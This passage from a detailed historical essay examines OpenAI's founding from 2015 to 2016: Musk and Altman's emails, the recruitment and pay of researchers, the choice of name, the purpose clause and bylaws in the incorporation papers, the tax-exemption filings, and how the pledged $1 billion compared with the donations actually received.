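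None of this settled who would control a finished AGI. Google could publish papers for years and stop when it had something worth keeping secret. TensorFlow was a tool for training networks and did not include Google's data or computers. Google owned DeepMind outright, so the ethics board would have had power only if Google chose to obey it.

Musk testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent when OpenAI was founded, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that he repeated the point that July, telling The Economist's editor that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI. PC Gamer reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's head, had agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015.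 Microsoft was a defendant in the case, so Nadella was not trying to help Musk, though he ran one of the companies that had fallen behind.

The figures in the emails are from slightly later, and they also show Google ahead. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. He was guessing about competitors in a message that asked for more hardware, but even a large error would leave Google far ahead. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a count of the papers submitted to a leading deep-learning conference. Google had 83, and the top American universities had between 20 and 30 each.

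That lead was still some way short of a monopoly. When Hinton and his two students auctioned their tiny company in 2012, Baidu stayed in the bidding until Google won at $44 million. Facebook was offering one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, while DeepMind had offered another researcher $250,000. Google also failed to keep Sutskever. The best evidence is that Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that until recently a university laboratory could compete with Google. A big cluster had let Google run more experiments at once, but it could not make a single large experiment go faster. Once researchers learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of GPUs, the cost of staying competitive rose by a factor of 10 to 100. So in 2015 Google mostly did not yet have the hardware advantage that would have justified the founders' fear. The founders deserve some credit if they saw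 it coming, but nothing in the 2015 emails suggests that they did.

The founders disagreed about how close the danger was. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever, who knew much more about the subject, answered that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. The founders seem to have been right about Google's lead, but Musk seems to have been too quick to think it would soon be decisive. They could reply that if the first AGI might give its owner permanent control, even a small chance of DeepMind building it was worth spending a good deal of money to reduce.

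OpenAI's founders could describe the danger of leaving AI to Google and DeepMind more easily than they could explain how an open laboratory would reduce it. Karpathy told Musk in 2018 that if OpenAI kept publishing but could not seriously compete, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a much larger scale. DeepMind had already used one of OpenAI's published algorithms in 2017.

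### The "AGI dictatorship" email

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided they needed more money than donations would bring, and were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, and Brockman told a colleague that Musk was close to immovable on holding 50 to 60%. On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as new directors joined. He expected to have about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

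A week later Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He wrote that they had been careless about what control would mean because planning for success had seemed arrogant. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while claiming to hate the job. They feared that he would keep control when the time came, whatever he intended now. Sutskever then applied the founding argument to Musk, who had funded OpenAI. It existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and Musk was worried that Hassabis might create one, so Sutskever argued that it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

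Musk would have said that his terms diluted his own power, but Brockman and Sutskever objected that he would decide whether to let that happen, at a moment when the company might be worth more than anything else on earth. The same doubt applies to Altman's five trustees of June 2015, and to any laboratory that plans to build AGI first and share it afterwards. OpenAI (2024) later gave this objection as its reason for refusing Musk's terms, in a statement written to answer his lawsuit, and the 2017 email supports that account.

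Musk replied to Sutskever's email nine minutes later, saying he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. In that email, Brockman and Sutskever had expressed doubts about Altman as well as Musk. They told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

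## How the founders assembled the laboratory

### Altman's plan of 24 June

On 24 June 2015, a month after first suggesting an AI project to Musk, Altman emailed him a five-point plan. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and the laboratory would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View, south of San Francisco. Altman proposed that he, Musk, Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz govern it. Someone else would eventually run the team, but that person "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". He asked Musk to come by about once a month to talk to the researchers, or at least to support the project publicly to help with recruiting.

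Altman's ideas about pay were more unusual. Startup employees normally own shares in their company, so they can get rich if what they build sells. Altman wanted his researchers to have "significant financial upside" that was "uncorrelated to what they build". The nonprofit would pay them a competitive salary, and Y Combinator would add shares in the startups it invested in. A researcher could then get rich if one of those startups succeeded, but would gain nothing extra by rushing out a profitable AI. Altman said this would remove "some of the conflict".

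In his email to Musk, Altman also expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Altman was therefore planning to keep some work back nearly six months before he told Steven Levy that everything would be open source, and Musk agreed to the whole plan that night. This is awkward for Musk, because his lawyers cited the email in a lawsuit accusing Altman of breaking an agreement to make AGI open source, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*.

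Much of the plan was carried out. The laboratory opened with nine founding members, a nonprofit owned its work, and the founding team received Y Combinator shares. However, the group settled in San Francisco rather than Mountain View, and the governing group of five never formed. In October, Altman told Musk that he hoped to have Gates "locked down next week" as a donor, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, but Gates gave nothing. Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk said he had asked four times and that Gates had never even come by the office, according to Lopatto and Lawler's (2026) courtroom notes. Neither Omidyar nor Moskovitz appears in the announcement.

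In the same October email, Altman suggested that he and Musk start as the only two members of a safety board, with the option of adding three more over the following year. Under the June plan, three people who had not started the project could have outvoted the two organisers, whereas the October board would at first have had no other members. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to pay for something that went in the wrong direction.

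### The dinner, the list and the trip to Napa

Brockman came to the project through Stripe, his old employer. When he decided to leave, the company's chief executive, Patrick Collison, sent him to Altman for advice, hoping Altman would talk him into staying. Brockman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that Altman concluded within three minutes that he was leaving and asked what he would do next. Brockman said he was thinking about something in AI, and Altman said he was too.

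Altman and Brockman met again that summer at a dinner in Menlo Park with Musk, Sutskever and a handful of others. In an early blog post, Brockman dated the dinner to August and wrote that the guests brought their own ideas, but Musk and Altman already had "a crisp vision" of a project to build safe AI for humanity's benefit. Brockman rode home with Altman, and the two began looking for a team.

The founders had money and organisers but no leading AI researcher. Brockman did not know the field well, and until recently had known only one person who worked in it. Cade Metz's April 2016 Wired article, *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, reports that he went to Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, who drew up a list of the best researchers in deep learning. Brockman contacted as many of them as he could. Many liked the idea, but few wanted to commit before they knew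 who else would. So Brockman picked the ten he wanted most and took them to a winery in the Napa Valley for a day. At the end of the visit he asked them all to join and gave them three weeks to decide, and most said yes.

The trip let each candidate see that the others were serious. Brockman told Metz that even the drive had helped, because people stuck in a car together have to talk. Ten years later, he told the jury a similar story, that the group had sat in traffic for an hour and a half before the launch without noticing. His accounts are consistent, but he is the main source for all of them.

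The group also planned its research. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman* traces a three-step plan to the Napa trip, and Brockman remembers writing the steps down in November 2015 in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020). The first step was to solve reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind DeepMind's Atari program. The second was to solve unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled data. The third was to "gradually learn more complicated things". The plan is thin, but it suggests that the recruits were joining to build general AI, not only to study its dangers.

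### A charity, a company or both

In the autumn the project still belonged to Y Combinator. The founders had first meant it to be the firm's research arm, according to Brockman's testimony in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, and the first recruits received their offers from YC Research. On Friday 20 November Altman sent Musk a proposed structure for "YC AI", a Delaware nonprofit. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on its board and elect two outsiders, and the three of them would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In June Altman had wanted to keep whoever ran the team off the board, but this proposal offered a seat to Sutskever, who would direct the research.

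Musk objected that the laboratory should be independent of Y Combinator, though supported by it, and "not what sounds like a subsidiary". He also thought that paying people a nonprofit salary along with Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with shareholders and a charity alongside it. He did not say which of the two would employ the researchers or own what they built.

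Musk's second objection was to giving researchers Y Combinator shares, an arrangement Altman had designed to prevent conflicts of interest. Both men had a point. The shares gave researchers no reason to make the laboratory itself profitable, but some reason to help Y Combinator's startups, which might want early access to the laboratory's work, and Altman ran both organisations. Musk's own proposal, two days later, had the same flaw. He suggested a cash bonus that employees could exchange for stock in Y Combinator or, potentially, in SpaceX, his rocket company.

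By then he also seems to have changed his mind about the company. In another November email, which Field summarises, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a charity with no company attached. It would focus on the arrival of strong AI "distributed widely to humanity". He still hoped it would one day take in more than it spent, but any surplus would stay in its reserves. Field gives only the month, but this email almost certainly came after the one about a C corp, because Musk mentions a great call with Brockman in it, and Brockman wrote to him on Sunday 22 November about a call they had just had.

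That order matters because each side in the later lawsuit emphasized a different half of it. In 2024, OpenAI published the email of 20 November as evidence that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start. Musk testified that the nonprofit form had been non-negotiable (Robertson, 2026) and that he could have started a for-profit but "specifically chose not to" (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Musk appears to have suggested a company on the Friday, dropped the idea within days, and then asked for a charity in firmer terms than Altman had used. The idea of a nonprofit was certainly not Musk's, since Altman had suggested one in his email of 25 May, and Brockman also credits Altman with it.

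Brockman gave a more practical reason for the nonprofit form in Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*. He said it would let the researchers concentrate on long-term science without pressure from investors. His inspiration was Xerox PARC, the California laboratory that developed the graphical user interface and Ethernet. PARC had the kind of research freedom Brockman wanted, but it was part of a photocopier company, not a nonprofit.

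Musk got his independent charity, but it stayed close to Y Combinator. Altman offered space in the firm's building and the help of its lawyers, YC Research became a donor, and the founding team kept its Y Combinator shares.

### Freemind, Axon and OpenAI

Because the laboratory would be independent of Y Combinator, it needed a name other than "YC AI". Musk first suggested "Freemind", which he said conveyed digital intelligence "freely available to all", the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman offered "Axon", after the fibre that carries signals out of a nerve cell, or something connected with the mathematician Alan Turing. Musk liked the Turing idea but wanted to avoid any reference to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because it "sounds too much like we are replacing humans".

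On 23 November Brockman sent Musk the three best names for the laboratory that he and Altman had come up with the night before (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). They were Axon, AI Summer and Difference Engine, the last after a Victorian calculating machine. Musk thought Axon was the best of the three, but that it was too biological and sounded like the oil company Exxon. He was still considering Freemind, partly because it resembled "Freeman", the scientist hero of the video game Half-Life. Brockman then suggested "Cogito", Latin for "I think", which he liked for its "nice individualistic feel". Musk said he could support that and wrote that most people would not get the Latin, "but the ones we want to join will".

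Cogito remained a candidate into December, when Brockman proposed "Consider". Musk found that name "nannyish and self-righteous", according to SmartBranding's *Elon Musk on Naming OpenAI*. On 3 December he suggested "Open AI Institute" and pointed out that OpenAI.com was for sale. Within a day Brockman wrote that "OpenAI" was growing on him and that he was already negotiating with the domain's owner. The founders filed the certificate of incorporation under that name on 8 December.

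Musk told the court in 2026 that he "came up with the idea, the name" and recruited the key people. On another occasion he said the name had come out of discussions with Brockman, Altman and Sutskever, according to AIChief's *Musk*, a summary of a report in The Verge. Both accounts of the name fit the emails reasonably well. Musk proposed "Open AI" at the end of a conversation in which three people made suggestions, and Brockman dropped the word "Institute". Musk's claim to the idea is weaker, because the released emails begin with Altman proposing the project to him.

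There is less evidence for Musk's explanation of the name. In 2023 he tweeted that he had named it "Open" AI because it was an open-source nonprofit (Fortune, 2023). SmartBranding's summary of the December exchange mentions the sound of the names, the example of SpaceX's formal name (Space Exploration Technologies) and the web address, but not open source. The best support for Musk's account is his own explanation of the name Freemind ten days before that exchange. Yet intelligence that is "freely available to all" could just as easily mean a free service as free code.

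The December emails come from a separate trademark lawsuit. OpenAI sued Guy Ravine, the founder of Open Artificial Intelligence, over the name and won in 2025, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI wins trademark lawsuit against doppelganger company* (2025).

### Sutskever's decision

The founders wanted Sutskever more than anyone else, but he did not firmly commit until the day of the launch. In text messages that Brockman's lawyers showed the jury, Sutskever guessed that Musk might spend half a day a week with the group and feared that work could become "very stressful". He added that this would be hard to stop because Musk would be paying for the laboratory.

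Google was also trying to keep Sutskever. Brockman testified that Sutskever would agree to leave and then "waver", and that they talked it over several times, according to Local News Matters. As the announcement approached, Brockman pressed him, and Sutskever agreed in a last-minute text message.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes emails that Altman and Musk exchanged in the two hours before OpenAI's announcement, which was due at 1:30 p.m. on 11 December and listed Sutskever at the head of the research team. At 11:30 a.m., Altman wrote that he had "just got word" that DeepMind planned to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone in OpenAI the next day. He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the conference in Montreal. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to phone anyone who seemed unsure. At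 12:15 p.m., Altman replied that Sutskever was "committed committed" and had just given his word.

Musk and Brockman have each claimed the main credit for recruiting Sutskever. On the final day, at least, Musk was asking for news of the decision while others dealt with Sutskever directly. Musk could still have had an important conversation with him earlier, and Musk's fame and money made the offer more believable. But the messages show that Musk could also be a reason to hesitate.

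Altman's report about DeepMind also needs some caution, because it was second-hand, concerned offers for the following day, and came as he was asking for permission to raise salaries. But Metz confirms that rivals were bidding hard. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the recruits, told Metz that in the weeks before the launch he had turned down "borderline crazy" offers, worth two or three times what he considered his market value.

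### What the recruits gave up

In November the standard offer was a salary of $175,000, plus 0.25% of each batch of startups that went through Y Combinator during the researcher's employment. The offer also included health insurance, a recommended four weeks of holiday, and an agreement on confidentiality and the ownership of inventions. Silicon Valley employers routinely use such agreements, but this one required people who were about to found an open laboratory to keep its information confidential.

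On the morning of the launch, Altman proposed raising everybody's pay by between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. He believed the recruits were "all motivated by the mission", but he wanted to send "a good signal" that the founders would look after them. The next day the founders added $100,000 to each salary, an increase of 57%, and in return asked each person to promise personally to ignore all counter-offers.

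Brockman gave these figures in an email on 21 February 2016, in which he asked Musk what to offer the next hires and listed what competitors were paying.

| Researcher | Competitor | Yearly pay, as Brockman reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000 in all; he thought he could easily get $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | about $1.25 million, offered verbally |
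| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Various | Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably with stock on top |

Comparing these with OpenAI's $275,000 exaggerates the sacrifice, because it leaves out the Y Combinator shares. Brockman estimated their value roughly by assuming that nobody could sell for eight years and taking 20% off the eventual value for each year of waiting. On that basis, 0.12% of Y Combinator's stock, with an eventual value of about $750,000, was worth 750,000 × 0.8⁸, or roughly $125,000, at the time. If the founding team's 0.25% came on the same terms, it was worth about $260,000, making the total package around $535,000 a year. Brockman admitted that the stock was hard to value, and cautious people might have valued it at much less.

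The founding recruits did not all give up the same amount of pay. Zaremba gave up more than half of the pay Facebook had mentioned. Schulman's OpenAI salary alone, after the increase, was higher than DeepMind's whole offer, so we can infer very little from his choice about how he weighed money against the mission. Later recruits had a worse deal, with a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus that depended on a performance review and could fall to nothing. Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut. Brockman suspected that OpenAI had lost an intern because it paid $9,000 a month when Google paid about $11,000.

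Several of these people clearly turned down money to join, but it is harder to say that they did so for the mission. Sutskever told Metz that he chose OpenAI partly for the strength of the group and to a very large extent for its mission, and there is no particular reason to doubt him. But OpenAI also offered good colleagues and the freedom to publish, which matter a lot to researchers. Apple was offering $550,000 in cash, and Brockman did not think "anyone good" was accepting. So leading researchers were refusing large sums from Apple too, and their refusals can be explained without a charitable mission.

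The founders soon used pay as well as the mission to recruit researchers. Brockman's email lists himself, Sutskever and Trevor Blackwell as "special cases" outside the usual pay scale, without giving their figures, and Musk replied that the offers should be higher. Goodfellow, who had told Brockman that money was not his main concern but that he wanted to be able to buy a house, joined in March. Metz later reported in The New York Times that, according to OpenAI's tax return, it paid Goodfellow more than $800,000 and Sutskever more than $1.9 million for 2016.

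## What the incorporation papers and tax application promised

To hire researchers and accept tax-deductible gifts, OpenAI had to file papers in Delaware, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and with California's attorney general. These papers are more binding than the announcement because a charity's directors have a legal duty to pursue its stated purpose. The best single source is OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which its lawyers sent to California with copies of the certificate of incorporation, the bylaws and the IRS's letter granting tax exemption.

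### The purpose clause

Jonathan Levy, a lawyer at Y Combinator, signed the certificate of incorporation on 8 December 2015, the day Musk and Altman were trading drafts of the announcement. Under its third article, the corporation's specific purpose was to "provide funding" for AI research and for developing and distributing AI technology. The public was to benefit from the results, and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The announcement, published three days later, did not include the term "open source".

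The words "seek to" in the clause create only a duty to try. The directors would keep the promise if they considered releasing a program and found a good reason not to, but they would break it if they decided never to consider releasing anything.

"When applicable" is vaguer, because the certificate does not define when open source applies or name anyone to decide. The phrase could mean whenever OpenAI has finished software to release, whenever a release would benefit the public, or whenever a release suits OpenAI's plans. The second reading is the most natural, since "for the public benefit" comes just before the phrase. Under that reading, the directors could withhold a program they thought dangerous. Withholding one because secrecy was more profitable would be harder to justify, although they could argue that the income would fund more research for the public.

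The clause also applies only to "technology", so it does not require OpenAI to publish papers. It contains nothing about safety or human-level AI. The word "funding" fits a foundation that gives grants better than a laboratory with its own researchers, and the bylaws have a whole article on grants.

### What it means to dedicate property to charity

Under article five, all the corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in article three. The rest of the article restates the usual 501(c)(3) rules on private gain and leftover assets.

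OpenAI could still spend donations on salaries, sell its computers or license a program to a company, as long as it got a fair price and used the money for its purpose. It could not give the program to its founders or sell it to them for a dollar.

The law professors Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, explain that federal tax law requires exempt charities in Delaware to state where their assets will go when they close. The wording therefore tells us little about the founders' intentions, but it has legal force. In an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not for Private Gain (2025) cites *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case in which Delaware's supreme court held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. Both attorneys general can enforce that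 duty, Delaware's because OpenAI incorporated there and California's because it keeps its assets there. In its agreement with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice (2025) said the attorney general is primarily responsible for making charities comply with their articles of incorporation.

It is less clear whether "irrevocably" ties the property to OpenAI's original purpose or only to charity in general. The fifth article refers back to the third, which the directors can amend. Aprill and colleagues write that Delaware's courts treat a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes. But they add that whether existing assets must stay with those purposes depends on the state and on any restrictions on the assets.

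### The safety rule that is not in the bylaws

Under Altman's "YC AI" plan of 20 November 2015, the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman told Musk, in the email that Field quotes, that they would write this rule into the bylaws and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to it. A month earlier, he had called his proposed safety board the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous.

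OpenAI's bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016 and run to eleven pages, do not require anybody to get consent before releasing anything. The word "safety" does not appear in them, and "technology" appears once, in a list of ways to notify directors of a meeting.

Musk had objected to other parts of Altman's plan in his reply, but not to this one. The founders may have inadvertently dropped it when they gave up the Y Combinator structure.

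The board could still block a release, because the bylaws put all the corporation's activities under its direction, but only if it heard about the release in time. Altman's rule would have made the researchers ask first, which matters in a laboratory that encouraged them to publish and whose directors had other companies to run. The board could also have set up a safety committee by majority vote. But the bylaws allowed only directors to sit on a committee that exercised the board's powers. A committee with outside members could only advise, so it could not have blocked a release itself.

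Under the bylaws, the directors answered to almost nobody else inside the organisation. The bylaws allowed between one and seven directors, who were also the corporation's "members". As members, they elected and removed directors and voted on changes to the bylaws and the certificate. The certificate provides for no members, but under either document nobody outside the board had a vote. In August 2017 OpenAI listed three directors: Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, who was also its president. Sutskever, whom Altman had meant to put on the board, was not listed.

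OpenAI sent California these same bylaws that August, so nobody had added the safety rule in the first twenty months. The directors must have changed the bylaws later, because OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists eight directors, one more than the original limit.

### What OpenAI told the IRS and California

OpenAI made its clearest written promises about openness and commerce in its application for tax exemption, which it filed on 1 September 2016 and gave to a reporter in 2024. According to the Associated Press's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the IRS that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment" and had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies. It intended to make its research freely available to the public "on a nondiscriminatory basis",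 release results regularly on its website and share its software under open-source licences. It called regular sharing with the public "central to the mission".

The tax application is much firmer than the certificate, with no "seek to" or "when applicable" in the passages that the Associated Press quotes. The words "on a nondiscriminatory basis" come from the Treasury regulation on scientific research in the public interest, so OpenAI chose its wording partly to satisfy the IRS. That makes the application weaker evidence of the founders' ideals, but it was still a formal statement to the government, which applicants sign under penalty of perjury.

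The statements about commerce describe plans, which a charity may change. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer whom the Associated Press interviewed, thought the application looked typical. He said OpenAI had to report later changes on its annual returns and had done so. On this view, the application would be a serious problem for OpenAI only if the founders already intended in September 2016 to build a business. The known negotiations over a for-profit company took place a year later, although in November 2015 Musk had suggested pairing a company with the nonprofit before dropping the idea.

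OpenAI also told the IRS that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. This could still be consistent with openness. An open-source licence is a permission from the copyright holder, so OpenAI had to own its code to license it to everybody. Ownership also let it choose different terms for its next program, including charging for it.

Altman, then one of four founding directors, had lent the nonprofit $10 million, which the application listed among its assets. The loan is surprising because donors had promised the charity $1 billion, and a loan, unlike a donation, has to be repaid.

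OpenAI planned to train a program to play many games, build a robot to do housework, and develop technology that could "follow complex instructions in natural language". The Associated Press called the plans quaint, though the last one fairly describes ChatGPT.

The IRS granted the tax exemption on 3 November 2016 and backdated it to the day of incorporation. It also classed OpenAI as a public charity rather than a private foundation. Tax law generally prevents a private foundation from owning more than a fifth of a business, so this classification became valuable once OpenAI wanted to run one.

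| | Announcement | Certificate | Bylaws | Tax application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 11 December 2015 | 8 December 2015 | 4 January 2016 | 1 September 2016 |
| Sharing | Encourages researchers to publish; patents shared | "Seek to open source technology", "when applicable" | Nothing | Research free to the public; software under open-source licences |
| Business | No need for financial return; work with companies | No private gain | Deals with directors' own companies allowed if fair or if the other directors approve | No plans for commercial products or joint ventures |
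| How OpenAI can change it | At will | Directors vote, then file in Delaware | Directors vote | Report new activities to the IRS |

California requires a charity to register within 30 days of first receiving assets. OpenAI gave that date as 7 January 2016 and registered on 28 August 2017, about a year and a half late. On the registration form, it described its primary activity with a version of the announcement's goal and added that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". This answer only describes what OpenAI was doing, and its legal purpose is the one in its certificate of incorporation. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer group, nevertheless quoted part of the answer as OpenAI's "express purpose" when it asked the attorney general to consider dissolving the nonprofit.

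By then the founders were planning something different. In July 2017 Brockman had written to Musk that OpenAI should be a research nonprofit through the end of the year and a for-profit from 2018, according to Field. The form had no question about future plans, so the answer was not false, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it about where OpenAI was heading.

### How "open source" left the certificate

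OpenAI changed how it described its mission about two years before it changed its legal purpose. Its Charter of April 2018 gave the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI repeated this in the post that introduced its for-profit subsidiary (OpenAI, 2019). Not for Private Gain gives 23 April 2020 as the date the nonprofit filed an amended certificate with similar wording.

The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, reproduces the purpose clause from both versions. The new version gives the specific purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by doing or funding research. OpenAI may also support efforts to develop the technology "safely", a condition the 2015 clause did not include. The sentence about open source has been changed so that the corporation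 will "seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit, and it keeps the qualifier "when applicable".

"Distribute" covers much more than "open source". A company that sells access to a program over the internet distributes it in a sense, while keeping the code and the trained model to itself. OpenAI started offering such access in 2020. In its tax return for that year, OpenAI described an interface through which approved developers could build its language model GPT-3 into their apps, subject to its review of each app. It also reported a joint venture with a taxable entity, its own for-profit partnership, and said it controlled the partnership and required it to put the charitable purpose ahead of profit. The return's mission statement no longer included the line about openly sharing plans and capabilities.

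In the same return, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had made significant changes to its governing documents. That answer could be true, because the question covers only changes since the previous return, which OpenAI may well have filed after April 2020.

People on several sides have confused the two versions of the certificate. Field, describing the trial exhibits, dates the AGI wording to 8 December 2015. But the copy that OpenAI sent to California in 2017 contains the open-source clause and has Delaware's stamp from 8 December 2015, so the AGI wording must be later. The exhibit was probably the amended certificate, since such documents normally give the original filing date. Aprill and colleagues made the opposite mistake in March 2024, when they quoted the open-source purpose as if it were still in force. In April 2025, in a passage that Not for Private Gain quotes, OpenAI's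 lawyers told the court that OpenAI had had one mission since December 2015, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. That fairly summarizes the spirit of the announcement, but OpenAI did not add AGI to its legal purpose until 2020.

The *Petition for Attorney General Action* argues that the amendment was illegal. It reads a 1953 California case, *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, to mean that OpenAI had to keep using earlier donations, and whatever it had built with them, for the earlier purpose. The petitioners accept that there are reasons to worry about open-source AI but think OpenAI made the change to benefit investors. The for-profit was a year old and OpenAI was about to start selling access to its models, so the timing is consistent with that explanation, though it is equally consistent with the directors having come to think open release was dangerous. Another weakness in the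 legal argument is that the original clause never required OpenAI to open-source everything, so the petitioners would have to show which technology it covered. In its reply to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described its history as "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission".

The attorneys general let the 2025 restructuring go ahead on conditions that protected the nonprofit's AGI mission. Not For Private Gain reports that one condition required the new company's certificate to adopt that mission as its public benefit, and another required its directors to consider only that mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

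## The pledged billion dollars and the money that arrived

OpenAI never received anything close to a billion dollars in donations. In a motion against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) cited its tax filings to put the donations it received between 2016 and 2020 at about $133.2 million. That is a little over 13% of the pledge. Donations then nearly stopped, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI*, a May 2023 study of the filings, found just $3,066 for 2021. It is less clear whether anybody broke a promise, because the announcement did not explain who owed what, and OpenAI asked its donors for only a small part of the total in its first year.

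### Where the figure came from

In October 2015, Altman and Musk were discussing much smaller sums. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked whether he could donate another $30 million over five years. Altman also doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would give anything, because Facebook had its own AI lab.

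That summary is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. In it, Musk alone gives $130 million, but Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million in total, according to the statement OpenAI published in March 2024. In February 2016, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year and explained that he needed more than he had first budgeted. If Musk had already agreed to consider $130 million over five years, or $26 million a year, that request would have been a reduction. More likely, the $30 million, or $6 million a year, was Musk's share of a $100 million total.

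The $1 billion figure first appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* in Musk's 22 November reply to Brockman's draft announcement. Musk wanted a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed saying they were starting with a $1 billion funding commitment and added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

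Musk chose the number for how it would sound, but he also offered to cover whatever other donors did not give. He did not list any pledges that added up to a billion dollars, and he would have had little need to make that offer if the founders had such a list.

The announcement turned this into a joint commitment by nine funders and did not mention Musk's guarantee. Later accounts often make the opposite mistake and treat the whole pledge as his. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he "pledged $1 billion in donations", and Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had said at its launch that Musk was committing as much as $1 billion, though OpenAI had not said this publicly. The error makes little difference to the amount, because under the November email Musk owed $1 billion minus whatever others gave.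 They gave about $95 million, so his part would have been roughly $905 million.

Musk agreed in court that he had said he would commit "up to a billion dollars", according to The Verge's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026).

### The budget of February 2016

Eleven weeks after the launch, the founders settled on an actual budget. In an email that The Tech Emails Files dates to 25 February 2016, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. He said he needed more than he had planned because of salaries in the field and the speed at which Musk wanted to grow. Musk was partly responsible for both, since he had just told Brockman to raise his offers to recruits.

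Musk agreed. The Verge reports from the exhibit that Altman was to contribute $10 million a year and other donors $5 million a year between them. That makes $35 million a year, or $105 million over three years. The founders had announced $1 billion, which would have lasted more than 28 years at that rate, and then budgeted for almost exactly the amount that Musk thought would sound hopeless.

The budget does not by itself show that the pledge was empty, because OpenAI had warned in its announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. A tenth of the pledge over three years is more than a tiny fraction, but it is roughly what that warning would have led readers to expect.

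Altman was counting on only $5 million a year from everyone except Musk and himself. That group made up seven of the nine announced donors, including two large companies and the billionaires Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman. Altman was well placed to know what they had promised, yet he expected $15 million from all of them over three years, or 1.5% of the pledge. He may have left out donated computing time or expected larger gifts later, but most of the billion seems to have depended on Musk from the start.

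### Income and computing costs

OpenAI's income fell short even of this budget, at least at first. The table's revenue and staff figures come from The Verge, based on tax returns that lawyers showed at the trial. Its figures for cloud computing (renting other companies' computers over the internet) come from TechCrunch.

| Period | Income | Cloud computing | Employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | about $13 million | $2.3 million | 52 |
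| 2017 | about $33 million | $7.9 million | 99 |
| 2018 to 2020 | about $87 million | $30.6 million in 2018 alone | |
| 2021 | $3,066 in donations | | |

The $87 million is the $133.2 million minus income from the first two years. It is approximate because a little of that income did not come from donations.

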